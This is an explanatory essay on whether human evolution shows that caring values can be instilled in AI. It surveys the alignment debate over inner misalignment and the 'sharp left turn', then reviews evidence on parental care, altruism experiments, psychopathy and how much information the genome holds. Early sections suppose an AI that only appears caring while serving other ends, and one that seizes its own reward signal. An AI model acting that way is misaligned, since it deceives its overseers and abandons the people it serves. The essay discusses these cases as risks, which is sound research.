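# Human evolution as evidence that cooperative and caring values can be instilled

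## What is the argument from human evolution?

The argument from human evolution concerns AI alignment, which Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues define in *AI alignment is a human problem* as ensuring that AI systems behave in ways humans prefer. Natural selection kept traits only because they led to more copies of the genes behind them, yet it produced humans, some of whom adopt other people's children or buy malaria nets for strangers on another continent. Supporters conclude that if an unplanned process could produce creatures who care, engineers with a plan should be able to produce AI systems that care.

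Caring, in this sense, means wanting another's welfare for its own sake. A shopkeeper who treats customers well to keep their business behaves prosocially, that is, in a way that benefits others, but may not care about them. The difference matters for AI because a system that helps people only as a means to something else would look just like a caring one until helping no longer served that purpose.

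### Selection, learning and training

Offspring differ slightly from their parents, partly through random copying errors in their genes. Suppose one such error makes a mother respond a little faster to the cries of her young. If more of them survive as a result, the next generation contains more carriers of the altered gene, and after many generations nearly every mother may have it. This selection is blind in the sense that nobody chose the outcome. Biologists measure success in this process by inclusive genetic fitness, which is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives who carry copies of the same genes. A woman adds to her inclusive fitness by helping her sister raise a child but, other things being equal, not by raising an unrelated child.

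Genes build a brain with innate reward circuitry, but they do not contain a person's opinions or affections. Reward circuitry is a set of systems that mark some experiences (sweetness, warmth) as good and others as bad. Whatever the brain did just before a good experience becomes more likely to recur. Through this within-lifetime learning, experience changes the connections in a person's brain. Children do not inherit these changes from their parents. A woman who has learned Portuguese passes on the capacity for language, but her child still has to learn Portuguese from scratch.

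Developers of modern AI systems use another procedure, gradient descent. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together determine what output follows from a given input. A formula called the loss function scores how wrong the output is. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the score, and the training program moves all the parameters one small step that way before it repeats the cycle on new examples. In symbols:

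θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes (one per parameter) and η for the step size. The loss may measure how badly the network predicts the next word of a text, or how far its answers fall short of what human raters approve of.

Natural selection and gradient descent both keep what does well by some criterion, but neither guarantees that the resulting creature or program adopts that criterion as its goal. It may instead pursue a proxy, something that correlated with the criterion in past conditions. Hunger and sexual pleasure are proxies because for most of human history they led to survival and children. Researchers call it inner misalignment when a trained system's goals differ from its training criterion. (Outer misalignment is when the developer picks a criterion that fails to capture what he or she wanted.) Inner misalignment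 can go unnoticed until conditions change and the proxy no longer leads to what the criterion rewards, as happened when contraception let people have sex without reproducing.

### From a warning to a precedent

The best-developed use of this comparison in 2022 was pessimistic. In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would be lethal. He argued that selection had shaped human ancestors by one exact and simple criterion, genetic fitness, yet their descendants do not pursue it. The timing also worried him. On his account, modern humans arose over about 50,000 years, and farming appeared some 40,000 years in without breaking the match between human behaviour and fitness. That match broke later, when a burst of technologies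 such as contraception arrived too quickly for selection to adapt people to them.

He also gave a reason to expect the pattern to repeat. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it does not correct a wrong goal that happens to produce good behaviour during training. Abilities should therefore carry over to new conditions further than good goals do. One objection is that gradient descent differs from natural selection. He answered that humanity is the only observed case of an outer process producing a general intelligence, and that people who look elsewhere for evidence are setting that case aside.

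His colleague Nate Soares used apes as his example. They could not reason about genetic fitness, so hunger and pleasure kept them fed and breeding. Their descendants can reason about it, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares expected a "sharp left turn" in AI, a point at which a system begins to work well far outside its training conditions while the good behaviour it learned in training breaks down.

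*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a forum post from the same year, accepted the comparison but drew a different conclusion. Its author observed that most people want children, not only sex, and that most would make a real sacrifice to help a stranger or save tigers from extinction. Most would also refuse perfect bliss in exchange for the death of everyone else. None of this resembles the "paperclip maximiser" of alignment thought experiments, a machine that sacrifices everything to a single arbitrary goal. The author was unsure of the cause but guessed that human reward circuitry might be unusually good, that pleasure might have a ceiling, or that people might simply have lacked the intelligence and power to do worse. The last guess, if correct, would make the example much less reassuring.

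Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, and his collaborator Alex Turner argued that humans are evidence about alignment. They reasoned that intelligent and often caring minds already exist, so some mechanism produces the caring. They thought alignment researchers should study that mechanism before speculating about designs nobody has seen work. Some readers objected that the biological explanations for human kindness don't apply to AI, because a machine shares no genes with people and a powerful enough one would not need their goodwill. Pope replied in the same thread that these explanations show why selection favoured kindness, but not how a brain becomes kind. He pointed out that the Wright brothers studied birds and did not need to re-evolve them.

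Pope (2023) then challenged Soares's forecast directly in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The essay won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. Yudkowsky and Soares still hold their view. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and that imagining others' feelings led them to feel something similar themselves, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI has no humanlike brain to reuse this way. Another page of the supplement, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, adds that a second run of primate evolution might not produce kindness. Nobody can check this, and a single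 run cannot establish either that kindness was likely or that it was a fluke.

### Two comparisons that share a name

Participants in this debate often misunderstand each other because "evolution" can refer to two different comparisons. The first, the fitness comparison, compares inclusive genetic fitness with what people turn out to want. The second, the lifetime comparison, compares a person's genome, reward circuitry and surroundings with the values that person learns during their life.

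Raising an unrelated child can count as a failure in the fitness comparison and a success in the lifetime comparison. It is a failure in the first because the couple are acting on a proxy for reproductive success that, in this case, doesn't spread their genes, though how badly humans as a whole do by that standard is disputed. It is a success in the second because an ordinary genome and an ordinary upbringing have produced two people who want a child to flourish.

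Pope defends the lifetime comparison by arguing that selection only configured a learning process, which then built people's values from experience. Another participant in the *Pretty Good* thread made the stronger claim that once the genome is given, selection has no further influence on how a person thinks. Training an AI looks more like learning within a lifetime than like selection, since it too consists of a learning procedure, a source of reward and a stream of experience. The lifetime comparison also provides billions of cases, each with slightly different genes and a different childhood, whereas Yudkowsky had only one, the human species.

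The lifetime comparison does not show people simply chasing reward either. Most would turn down a life of artificial bliss, so they value things other than the reward signal that helped form their values. Turner and Pope welcome this difference. Someone whose brain rewarded time with a friend ends up valuing the friend, whereas an AI that valued only its own reward signal would have no use for people once it controlled the signal.

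However, the lifetime comparison takes the brain's reward circuitry as given and leaves out the long blind search that produced it. AI developers have to supply the counterpart themselves. Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning AI built along the lines of the brain, makes this objection in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He guesses that the innate drives behind compassion would fill hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program), and says nobody knows what those lines are. So the fitness comparison cannot be dropped altogether, because the lifetime comparison is evidence of what a good set of drives will do once it is in place, but little evidence of how hard such a set is to find.

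### The argument in premises

The full argument has five premises and a conclusion, and each step depends on an empirical question.

| Step | Claim | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People reliably care: most about their children, many to some degree about strangers. | How widely do people care about their children and about strangers? Does caring survive a changed upbringing, brain damage or power? |
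| 2 | The genetic channel was narrow: a genome holds far too little information to specify a brain connection by connection. | How much could the genome say about caring? |
| 3 | Selection was blind: no agent chose caring as the trait to produce. | Why did natural selection favour caring, and what did culture add? Did evolution hit its target? What does selection aimed at gentleness achieve? |
| 4 | Caring is a complex target: it takes a mind that can recognise others, grasp what is good for them and want it. | How does a brain that learns come to care? |
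| 5 | AI developers have better tools than selection had. | How far does training an AI system resemble evolution? |
| Conclusion | Developers can therefore instil caring in AI systems. | What have attempts to give AI systems caring motives found? |

The argument goes from a harder case to an easier one. Narrowness, blindness and complexity all make it look difficult for evolution to produce caring humans, but the reliability of human caring shows that it did. Developers have better tools, so their task looks easier.

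Whether evolution instilled caring "reliably" depends on how reliable the result needs to be. The forum question *Observation*, which asks how evolution and culture brought people to care about each other, opens with a guess that between 50 and 95 percent of people would refuse to press a button that killed all humans, even for a large personal benefit. One reply pointed out that, at the same rates, between one in twenty and one in two AIs would press it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in their supplement that people's values vary a great deal, which is a bad sign for an engineer who wants the same result every time. A rate of caring that lets people live together tolerably could be far too low for a few very powerful AI systems.

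The premise that evolution produced caring blindly has drawn the sharpest objections. *Observation* admits to not knowing how to write a program that cares about human welfare, but reasons that if evolution had produced such caring by accident, the task might not be that hard. One critic replied that this chooses the target after the fact, since people credit evolution with hitting it only because they prize caring. Another remarked that evolution also made plenty of creatures without the trait. The claim was then weakened from "easy" to "possible", which seems right, because the comparison across species shows only that caring can evolve. The evidence that it can arise reliably comes from the lifetime comparison, in which billions of brains built from similar genomes develop roughly similar concern for others.

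Natural selection can also favour a trait even though nobody steers it. Parents who look after their young leave more descendants, so selection favoured parental care. Love of one's own children is therefore weak evidence that caring arises without selection favouring it. Concern for distant strangers is stronger evidence, because it does not obviously help the giver's genes spread.

Supporters reason that if caring is complex and the genome could not specify it in detail, then a few fairly simple innate rewards plus ordinary experience must be enough to produce it. They find this encouraging because developers would then need only to find something equally simple. Byrnes agrees that the innate drives are simple compared with a large trained network, but he does not see how that helps anyone who does not know how those drives work.

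In an essay that Byrnes quotes at length, Pope and his co-author Nora Belrose argue that AI developers should be better than parents at instilling values because developers can inspect and alter every parameter. Parents, in their account, influence a child's brain from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably prosocial. Byrnes thinks this credits parents for the effects of inherited drives, like praising them for raising adults with four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the success of ordinary upbringing is little evidence of what training can do in a system without those drives.

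Developers have advantages that natural selection lacked. They choose the examples, which is why *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* likens them to breeders. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that their systems also learn very early, from human writing, what words like "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean, but cautions that a system can understand such a concept without being motivated by it. In the more recent *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes still takes people as a reason to think good prosocial motives are possible in a sufficiently humanlike AI, but he considers the question of what code would produce them unsolved.

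## How widely do people care about their children and about strangers?

The guess that most people would refuse to press a button that killed everyone had no data behind it. Researchers have measured less extreme behavior, such as how often parents harm their children and how often people return lost property to strangers. Most of these measures record what people do, which is an imperfect sign of what they want. The results also vary widely depending on whether the person who needs care is one's own child, a member of the same group, or a stranger.

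### Parents

In the United States, child-protection agencies confirmed abuse or neglect of 532,228 children in the 2024 fiscal year, or about 7.2 in every 1,000, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). The Child Welfare League of America (2026) reports that 76.3 percent of the perpetrators were parents and that neglect was the most common form, at 65.4 percent.

Wildeman, Emanuel and Leventhal (2014) estimated that agencies would confirm maltreatment of one US child in eight by the age of 18, although they confirmed it for only about one in a hundred in any single year. In *Lifetime Prevalence of Investigating Child Maltreatment Among US Children*, Kim, Wildeman and colleagues (2017) estimated that 37.4 percent of children go through a maltreatment investigation during childhood.

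These counts partly reflect how agencies work. New Jersey's rate in 2024 was 1.2 per 1,000 children and Maine's was 15.4, but Child Welfare Monitor calls it unlikely that children in Maine are really more than ten times worse off. Many cases never reach an agency, so surveys that ask people about their own childhoods find much more maltreatment. In a representative German sample from 2016, described in *Trends in child maltreatment in Germany*, 31 percent reported at least one type of moderate to severe maltreatment. Physical neglect was the most common type, at 22.5 percent, while 6.7 percent reported physical abuse.

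The figure rises again if it includes ordinary physical punishment. The WHO says six in ten children under five regularly suffer physical punishment or psychological violence from parents and other caregivers. According to End Corporal Punishment's *WHO publishes first report on corporal punishment*, the share of children whose caregivers admitted hitting them in the past month ranges from 30 percent in Kazakhstan to 77 percent in Togo. So the "failure rate" of parents can be under one percent or over half, depending on the definition and the period.

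None of these rates measures how many parents don't care about their children. A father who smacks his daughter for running into the road may love her and believe that the smack will keep her alive. A mother who neglects her son because she is addicted to opioids may still want him to do well. Conversely, some parents who feel very little for a child will feed and clothe it because they worry about what the neighbours would say.

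US states reported 1,773 child deaths from maltreatment in 2024, about 2.41 per 100,000 children. That was fewer than the year before, but Child Welfare Monitor attributes the fall to changes in how states count these deaths. Using partial figures for the same year, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2026) reports that 44.5 percent of the children who died were under one, and that a parent was among the perpetrators in 81.4 percent of deaths. If the 2024 rate held for the 18 years of a childhood, roughly one child in 2,300 would die this way. The true number is probably higher, since some of these deaths are mistaken for accidents.

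Modern rich countries are a favourable place to look for parental care, however, because they have contraception, legal abortion in many places, welfare payments and adoption agencies. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, in *Mother Nature* (1999), collected evidence from places and periods without these and concluded that human mothers do not automatically care for every infant, and that their commitment depends on their circumstances, above all on whether other people will help. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, parents left huge numbers of infants at foundling homes, and in many of these homes most of the infants died. Some parents knew their child would probably die, and some hoped to come back for the child. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia and Paraguay, Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy found in the 1980s that more than a third of the births they recorded had ended in infanticide,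 usually straight after delivery and often because the mother had no reliable partner. Women who had buried a newborn went on to raise later children with obvious affection.

Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, psychologists who studied homicide from an evolutionary perspective, looked for the same pattern in ethnographies of 60 societies. The ethnographies of 39 of them described when people killed infants. Most of the reasons fell into a few categories, such as doubtful paternity, a sick or deformed baby, or a mother without the means to raise it. These are roughly the circumstances in which an ancestral parent would have gained least, genetically, from raising the child. This makes parental love look strong but conditional, which is awkward for the argument from evolution, because an engineer who wanted an AI system to care about people would not want its caring to depend on whether it benefited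 the system.

Daly and Wilson also made the much-disputed claim, based on Canadian and British records, that stepfathers beat young children to death at more than 100 times the rate of genetic fathers. Critics replied that officials may be quicker to record a death as abuse when a stepfather is present, that nobody knew exactly how many children lived with one, and that stepfathers of small children tend to be young and poor. Gavin Nobes and colleagues (2019), in *Child Homicides by Stepfathers*, repeated the British analysis with newer data and found a ratio of about 16. It fell to about 6 once they allowed for the fathers' ages, and they found no extra risk for children above the age of four. The effect seems real but much smaller than first reported. Even on Daly and Wilson's figures, stepfathers killed only a few hundred in every million young stepchildren each year, so such killings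 were rare even though the children carried none of their stepfathers' genes.

### The group and the stranger

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) is the widest survey of how people rank others. It used the Gallup World Poll to question about 64,000 people in 60 countries, chosen to represent most of the world's population. Interviewers asked each person to imagine dividing $1,000 (scaled to local incomes) between two equally well-off people. One was a relative, friend, neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. Another question asked about a split between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world. Respondents could not keep any of the money.

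On average, people gave about 63 percent of the money to the closer person and 37 percent to the more distant one. About 27 percent of people split the money equally, and 6 percent always gave everything to the closer person. Family received the most in 55 of the 60 countries. The stranger's average share ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia, but nationality explained only 8.4 percent of the variation between individuals. People in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less generous to the stranger.

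This sounds like widespread concern for strangers, but the survey measures something narrower. In the model that Cappelen and colleagues use, each person attaches a weight α to the welfare of others. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of someone's money counts the same, the best share for the in-group member G against the stranger S is

x_G = α_G / (α_G + α_S)

A 63–37 split then implies that the stranger's welfare counts for a little under 60 percent as much as the in-group member's. But someone with weights of 0.9 and 0.52 would make the same split as someone with weights of 0.009 and 0.0052, who barely cares about either. The survey therefore measures how much people care about strangers relative to in-group members, but not how much they care about either. As a check, its designers compared the answers with whether people said they had helped a stranger in the past month.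 They found a real but weak link: people who split equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they had helped than people who gave the stranger nothing.

Games with real money at stake come closer to measuring how much people care about others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A proposer who cared only about money, and expected the same of the other player, would offer the smallest possible amount. For *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005), Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people play the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. People did not consistently play as the selfish model predicts in any of the 15 societies.

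A generous offer may only show fear of rejection, so researchers also use the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse the offer. People still typically give a fifth to a half of the sum, depending on the society. But the economist John List found in 2007 that American students gave far less when they could also take money from the other player. Since adding this option removed much of the generosity, some of it was probably an attempt to do what the experimenter seemed to expect.

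*Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (Cohn, Maréchal, Tannenbaum and Zünd, 2019) studied people who didn't know they were in an experiment and so couldn't be trying to please the experimenter. Assistants handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, the assistant gave the wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, museum, hotel, post office or police station, said he or she had found it outside, and left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent cases containing a shopping list, a key and business cards with an email address, so the employee could see what was inside and how to reach the owner. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45.

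Employees contacted the wallet's owner about 40 percent of the time when it held no money and 51 percent when it did, Scientific American reports. Economists and the general public had expected people to keep the fuller wallets. When the researchers put about $94 in the wallets in three countries, the rate rose to 72 percent. Witnesses and security cameras made no difference. The result covers employees at work, for whom returning a wallet could be part of the job, and not passers-by on the street. Employees sent no message about around half of the wallets with the standard sum, though some may have put the wallet away and forgotten it.

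### Is it caring?

Returning a wallet is prosocial, but people may do it for reasons other than concern for the owner. Cohn, quoted by the University of Zurich, explains the result by saying that people care more about seeing themselves as honest than about a small gain. On this account, a fuller wallet is harder to keep because keeping it feels more like theft. Wanting to see oneself as honest is different from caring about the owner, and also from concern for reputation in the usual sense, since nobody else need know.

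The key helps separate the two because it is valuable only to the owner. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* reports that when researchers left the key out in some countries, fewer employees got in touch. Keeping a wallet without a key is just as dishonest, so the difference suggests that some employees were thinking of the owner. But the key accounted for only part of the reporting, and the rest could reflect habit, honesty or a sense of duty.

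The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades on a more direct test. He started from the familiar objection that seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, so perhaps we help to stop our own discomfort. If witnesses have to stay and watch, selfish and caring ones will behave alike. If they can leave, a selfish witness should be more likely to do so than a caring one, because leaving ends the witness's discomfort without helping the sufferer.

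In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues had 44 female students, one at a time, watch what each believed was a live video of another student, Elaine, visibly suffering from electric shocks while she did a memory task. Elaine was an actress, and the video was a recording. Beforehand, the experimenters showed each student a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look either very similar to the student's own or very different. They expected similarity to produce more empathy. They told half of the students that they would watch only the first two of ten rounds, and the other half that they would have to watch all ten. After the second round, the experimenter asked each student whether she would be willing to take Elaine's place.

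| Share who offered to take the shocks | Could leave after two rounds | Had to watch to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different from them, most students left if they could, as the selfish explanation predicts. Nearly all of those who thought she was similar volunteered to take the shocks, whether or not they could leave. Each group had only 11 students, but later experiments by Batson and others produced the same pattern with other victims and other ways of raising empathy.

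Defenders of egoism, the view that all motivation is ultimately self-interested, offered several other explanations. One was that the students who felt for Elaine helped to avoid guilt or other people's disapproval, which they couldn't escape by leaving. Batson's group then ran studies in which nobody would find out who had refused, or in which refusing looked reasonable because most others had done so. People with high empathy still helped. Robert Cialdini suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In his 1987 experiments, people helped less if they believed that a drug was keeping their mood from changing. Batson's group found no such drop when they led people to expect that something else would soon improve their mood. Cialdini later proposed that empathy blurs the distinction between self and other, so that people who help Elaine are in a sense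 helping themselves.

No series of experiments can rule out every hidden reward an egoist might suggest. But the rewards researchers have tested have mostly failed to explain the results, and at some point the simpler explanation is that some people want the other person to be all right. This is decent evidence that caring in the strict sense exists, but much weaker evidence that it is the normal response to a stranger, because in the same experiment only two students in eleven stayed to help a woman who seemed unlike them when they were free to leave.

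### How early does it appear?

If children help others before they are old enough to worry about reputation, that worry can't explain their helping. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months. An adult dropped a marker and tried unsuccessfully to reach it, or walked into a closed cupboard with his arms full. He did not ask for help, thank the children or reward them. All but two of the children helped at least once, usually within seconds. In the control trials, the adult threw the marker down on purpose or bumped into the cupboard while trying to do something else. The children mostly did not step in during these trials, so they had evidently understood what he wanted.

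In a follow-up, Warneken and Tomasello gave some 20-month-olds a toy each time they helped. Once the toys stopped, these children helped less than others who had never received any. In 2012, Robert Hepach and colleagues found that two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, narrowed as much when someone else helped an adult in need as when the child did. Both findings are consistent with children wanting the adult's problem solved, but also with children liking to see an interrupted action finished. Handing someone a marker also takes a toddler very little effort. Nor does early helping show that the motive is inborn, because an 18-month-old has already spent a year and a half with people who hand things over, ask for them back and smile when they get them.

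Some researchers thought they had found moral judgement well before that age. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a puppet play in which a wooden shape with eyes struggled to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants were then offered the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. The result became widely cited as evidence that babies are born with a moral sense.

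The finding that infants prefer helpers to hinderers has not held up. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a replication by the ManyBabies consortium, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents, under a plan registered in advance. Of the 567 infants who remained after exclusions, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months, 49.34 percent of those shown the social version chose the helper. The corresponding figure in a comparison with a lifeless object was 55.85 percent, and neither result differed reliably from chance. Infants may have a weak preference, or develop one later, but the original numbers were far too high. Even a strong preference would have shown only whom infants like, not whether they wish anyone well. The evidence for early concern therefore comes mainly from toddlers, who have already learned a good deal.

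### People who seem not to care

Averages can hide a minority of people who largely lack concern for others. A combination of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsive or antisocial behaviour is usually called psychopathy. The standard measure is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, in which a trained assessor interviews the person, reads their file and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. In North America, the common threshold for psychopathy is a total of 30 out of 40.

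Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled studies of more than 11,000 people and estimated that 4.5 percent of adults have psychopathy. The estimate was 1.2 percent in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist. A British household survey by Jeremy Coid and colleagues (2009) used a shorter version of the checklist and found 0.6 percent. Self-report questionnaires tend to give higher estimates. The choice of threshold also affects the estimate, because psychopathic traits vary continuously across the population.

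None of these quite measures how many people don't care. The checklist gives points for impulsiveness and a criminal record, so a cold but law-abiding person may score low, while an impulsive thief who loves his children may score fairly high. One to five percent is a reasonable rough estimate of how many people have a marked lack of concern.

### What "reliably" can mean

Whether this evidence supports the premise depends on what "reliably" means. It could mean a high average level of care, a low rate of failure, or no catastrophic failures. Humans do much better on average care than on avoiding catastrophic failures.

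Most parents spend years of work and a large part of their income on their children and protect them from serious harm. People show strangers moderate goodwill, more if the stranger seems familiar and less if helping takes a lot of money or effort. This is often enough for a society, because someone who is refused help can usually ask another person.

A low failure rate is a stricter standard, and what counts as low depends on the number of chances to fail. Suppose that each agent independently has a probability p of lacking concern for others. The chance that at least one of n agents lacks it is

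1 − (1 − p)^n

If each agent independently has a 1.2 percent chance of being callous, the checklist figure, the chance that a group includes at least one callous agent is about 11 percent for ten agents, just over 50 percent for 58, and 70 percent for a hundred. Human societies can tolerate this risk because a callous person is usually no stronger than his neighbours, and relatives, employers and courts can restrain him.

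People do not meet the standard of no catastrophic failures. They wage wars and commit massacres, and some parents kill their children. In some times and places, many parents have done so. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which may not hold for AI systems. A developer can run a million copies of one trained model, and if that model doesn't care about people, neither do the copies. If one percent of humans are dangerous, the other ninety-nine percent can respond, but a one-percent failure rate among trained models could mean a one-percent chance that every copy is dangerous at once.

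## How much could the genome say about caring?

Human caring, though it sometimes fails, develops from genetic instructions that would fit on a memory stick. People who find this encouraging for AI often call the channel through which evolution shaped caring "low-dimensional". This can mean that the genome holds few bits, that the brain has only a few reward signals to steer learning, or that people's preferences vary along only a few dimensions, so that someone's answers to a handful of questions are enough to predict most of their other answers.

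None of these implies the others. A brain could have a single reward signal whose strength depends on a very long calculation. A very short rule can set up many signals, for instance by giving every patch of skin its own pain signal. Votes in a parliament may fall almost perfectly along a line from left to right, although nobody could work out a party's tax policy from its position on that line.

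### Counting the bits

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four chemical letters. Each letter takes two bits to specify, so the whole sequence can hold about 6.2 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. Each person inherits two copies, but they are so similar that the second adds little information.

Much of this DNA makes no detectable difference to survival or reproduction. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared pairs of mammal genomes and looked for stretches with fewer insertions and deletions than expected by chance, presumably because selection had removed harmful mutations there. They estimated that such stretches make up 7.1 to 9.2 percent of the human genome, which is 220 to 286 million bases, or about 55 to 72 megabytes at two bits per base. The ENCODE consortium reported a much higher figure, 80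 percent, because it counted DNA as functional if any of its biochemical tests detected activity there. But DNA can be chemically active without affecting the organism.

The lower figure is not exact either. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) point out in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that constrained DNA probably holds less than two bits per base, because several different sequences can often do the same job. But DNA without detectable constraint could hold a lot of information in total if selection slightly favours one base over another in very many places.

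Listing the brain's connections would take far more space than the genome has. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a list for the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, would need at least 10¹⁵ bits. The cortex has roughly ten billion neurons, so identifying one takes about 33 bits, and it has on the order of 100 trillion synapses. The list would be some 160,000 times too long for the whole genome and about two million times too long for the constrained part. By contrast, listing the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* would take at most about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million.

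The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, a mismatch researchers call the genomic bottleneck. Genes have to encode rules for growing connections instead. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" builds a grid of any size. Other rules use chemical markers on cell surfaces, which growing nerve fibres follow to their destinations.

So the genome cannot specify a love of one's children synapse by synapse, but the inborn part of caring could still be complex. Byrnes guessed that it would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode. Even a thousand lines of 50 characters each would take up only 50 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of what the constrained DNA can hold. The comparison is rough, since DNA is not a programming language and a line like "if the baby is crying" leaves out the instructions for recognising a cry. Still, the genome appears to have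 room for quite elaborate social drives alongside the instructions for building the rest of the body.

### How fast can selection add information?

Space in the genome is useful only if selection can fill it with information, which happens only through differences in who reproduces. Suppose every couple has eight children, and two survive to have children of their own. One child in four then reproduces, which amounts to at most two bits of selection, since log₂ 4 = 2.

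Robert Worden turned this intuition into a general limit in 1995 and defended it in a later postscript. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) argues that a species whose couples have N offspring on average can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits of information per generation in the long run. He measures information in traits, not DNA, so a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown. The limit applies to all traits combined, so he expects the design of the brain to gain less than one bit per generation.

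The geneticist Motoo Kimura had already arrived at a lower figure. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, tied the gain in information H to the substitutional load L_e, which is the fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces a worse one:

H = L_e / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L_e

Kimura's estimate of 0.199 for the load gives about 0.29 bits per generation. From this, he calculated in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) that higher animals had accumulated about 100 million bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

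The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction allows much faster gains. His model has a genome of G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. In a random population, fitness varies between individuals by an amount on the order of √G, so removing the bottom half raises the average by a similar amount. Sex then reshuffles the survivors' genes and restores the variation, so the next round of selection works just as well. A single death can therefore remove many bad variants. For a genome with 100 million useful bits, the gain could reach about 10,000 bits per generation.

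Worden replied that fitness behaves more like a product than a sum, because a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme in it fails, and an eye missing one essential part may be useless. This is a good objection to MacKay's model as a description of how new organs arise. But Worden goes too far in calling the model irrelevant to any real species, because genetic studies have found that many traits depend on a very large number of variants with small effects. The model may be a reasonable approximation for adjustments to existing traits, such as how strongly a mother responds to crying.

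Hledík and colleagues derived a more general bound. They define information as the difference between what evolves under selection and what would have evolved by chance alone. The gain per generation is at most

k × N × C

where N is now the size of the population, k is 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents, and C measures how much fitness varies between individuals. The earlier limits lacked the factor N because they assumed, in effect, that selection was strong and chance played no part. If selection is weak, it can tilt the odds at thousands of places in the genome at once, and each bit then costs far less.

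The different limits give very different answers for human evolution. The calculations assume that the human and chimpanzee lines split six million years ago and that a generation lasted 25 years, which makes 240,000 generations. They also assume that selection worked at the limit in every generation and that no gains were lost.

| Limit | Further assumptions | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
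|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | Load of 0.199 | 0.29 | 70,000 bits (9 kilobytes) |
| Worden, brain only | His ceiling of one bit | 1 | 240,000 bits (30 kilobytes) |
| Worden, all traits | Eight children per couple | 2 | 480,000 bits (60 kilobytes) |
| Hledík and colleagues | N = 10,000, k = 2, C = 0.03 | 600 | 144 million bits (18 megabytes) |

MacKay's model would reach its limit long before the end of this period, because nearly every bit would be good after tens of thousands of generations.

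The highest total in the table is about 2,000 times the lowest. The values of N, k and C come from an example by Hledík and colleagues, who doubt that real evolution sustained that rate. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. If one of the stricter limits is right, everything new in the human brain since the split fits into a few tens of kilobytes, and concern for strangers had to share that space with language and much else. Worden concludes that the human brain has very little new design compared with what it inherited from earlier mammals.

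Selection also has to preserve genetic information against mutation. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* starts from a mutation rate of about one error per 100 million bases per generation. If each harmful mutation takes one death to remove, selection can maintain only about 100 million bases. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* discusses the upper bound that Eliezer Yudkowsky derived from this, 25 megabytes of information in the genome. The bound is probably too low, because Rands and colleagues found more than 200 million constrained bases, and Hledík and colleagues showed that weak selection on many sites can, in theory, maintain far more information than one death per harmful mutation would allow.

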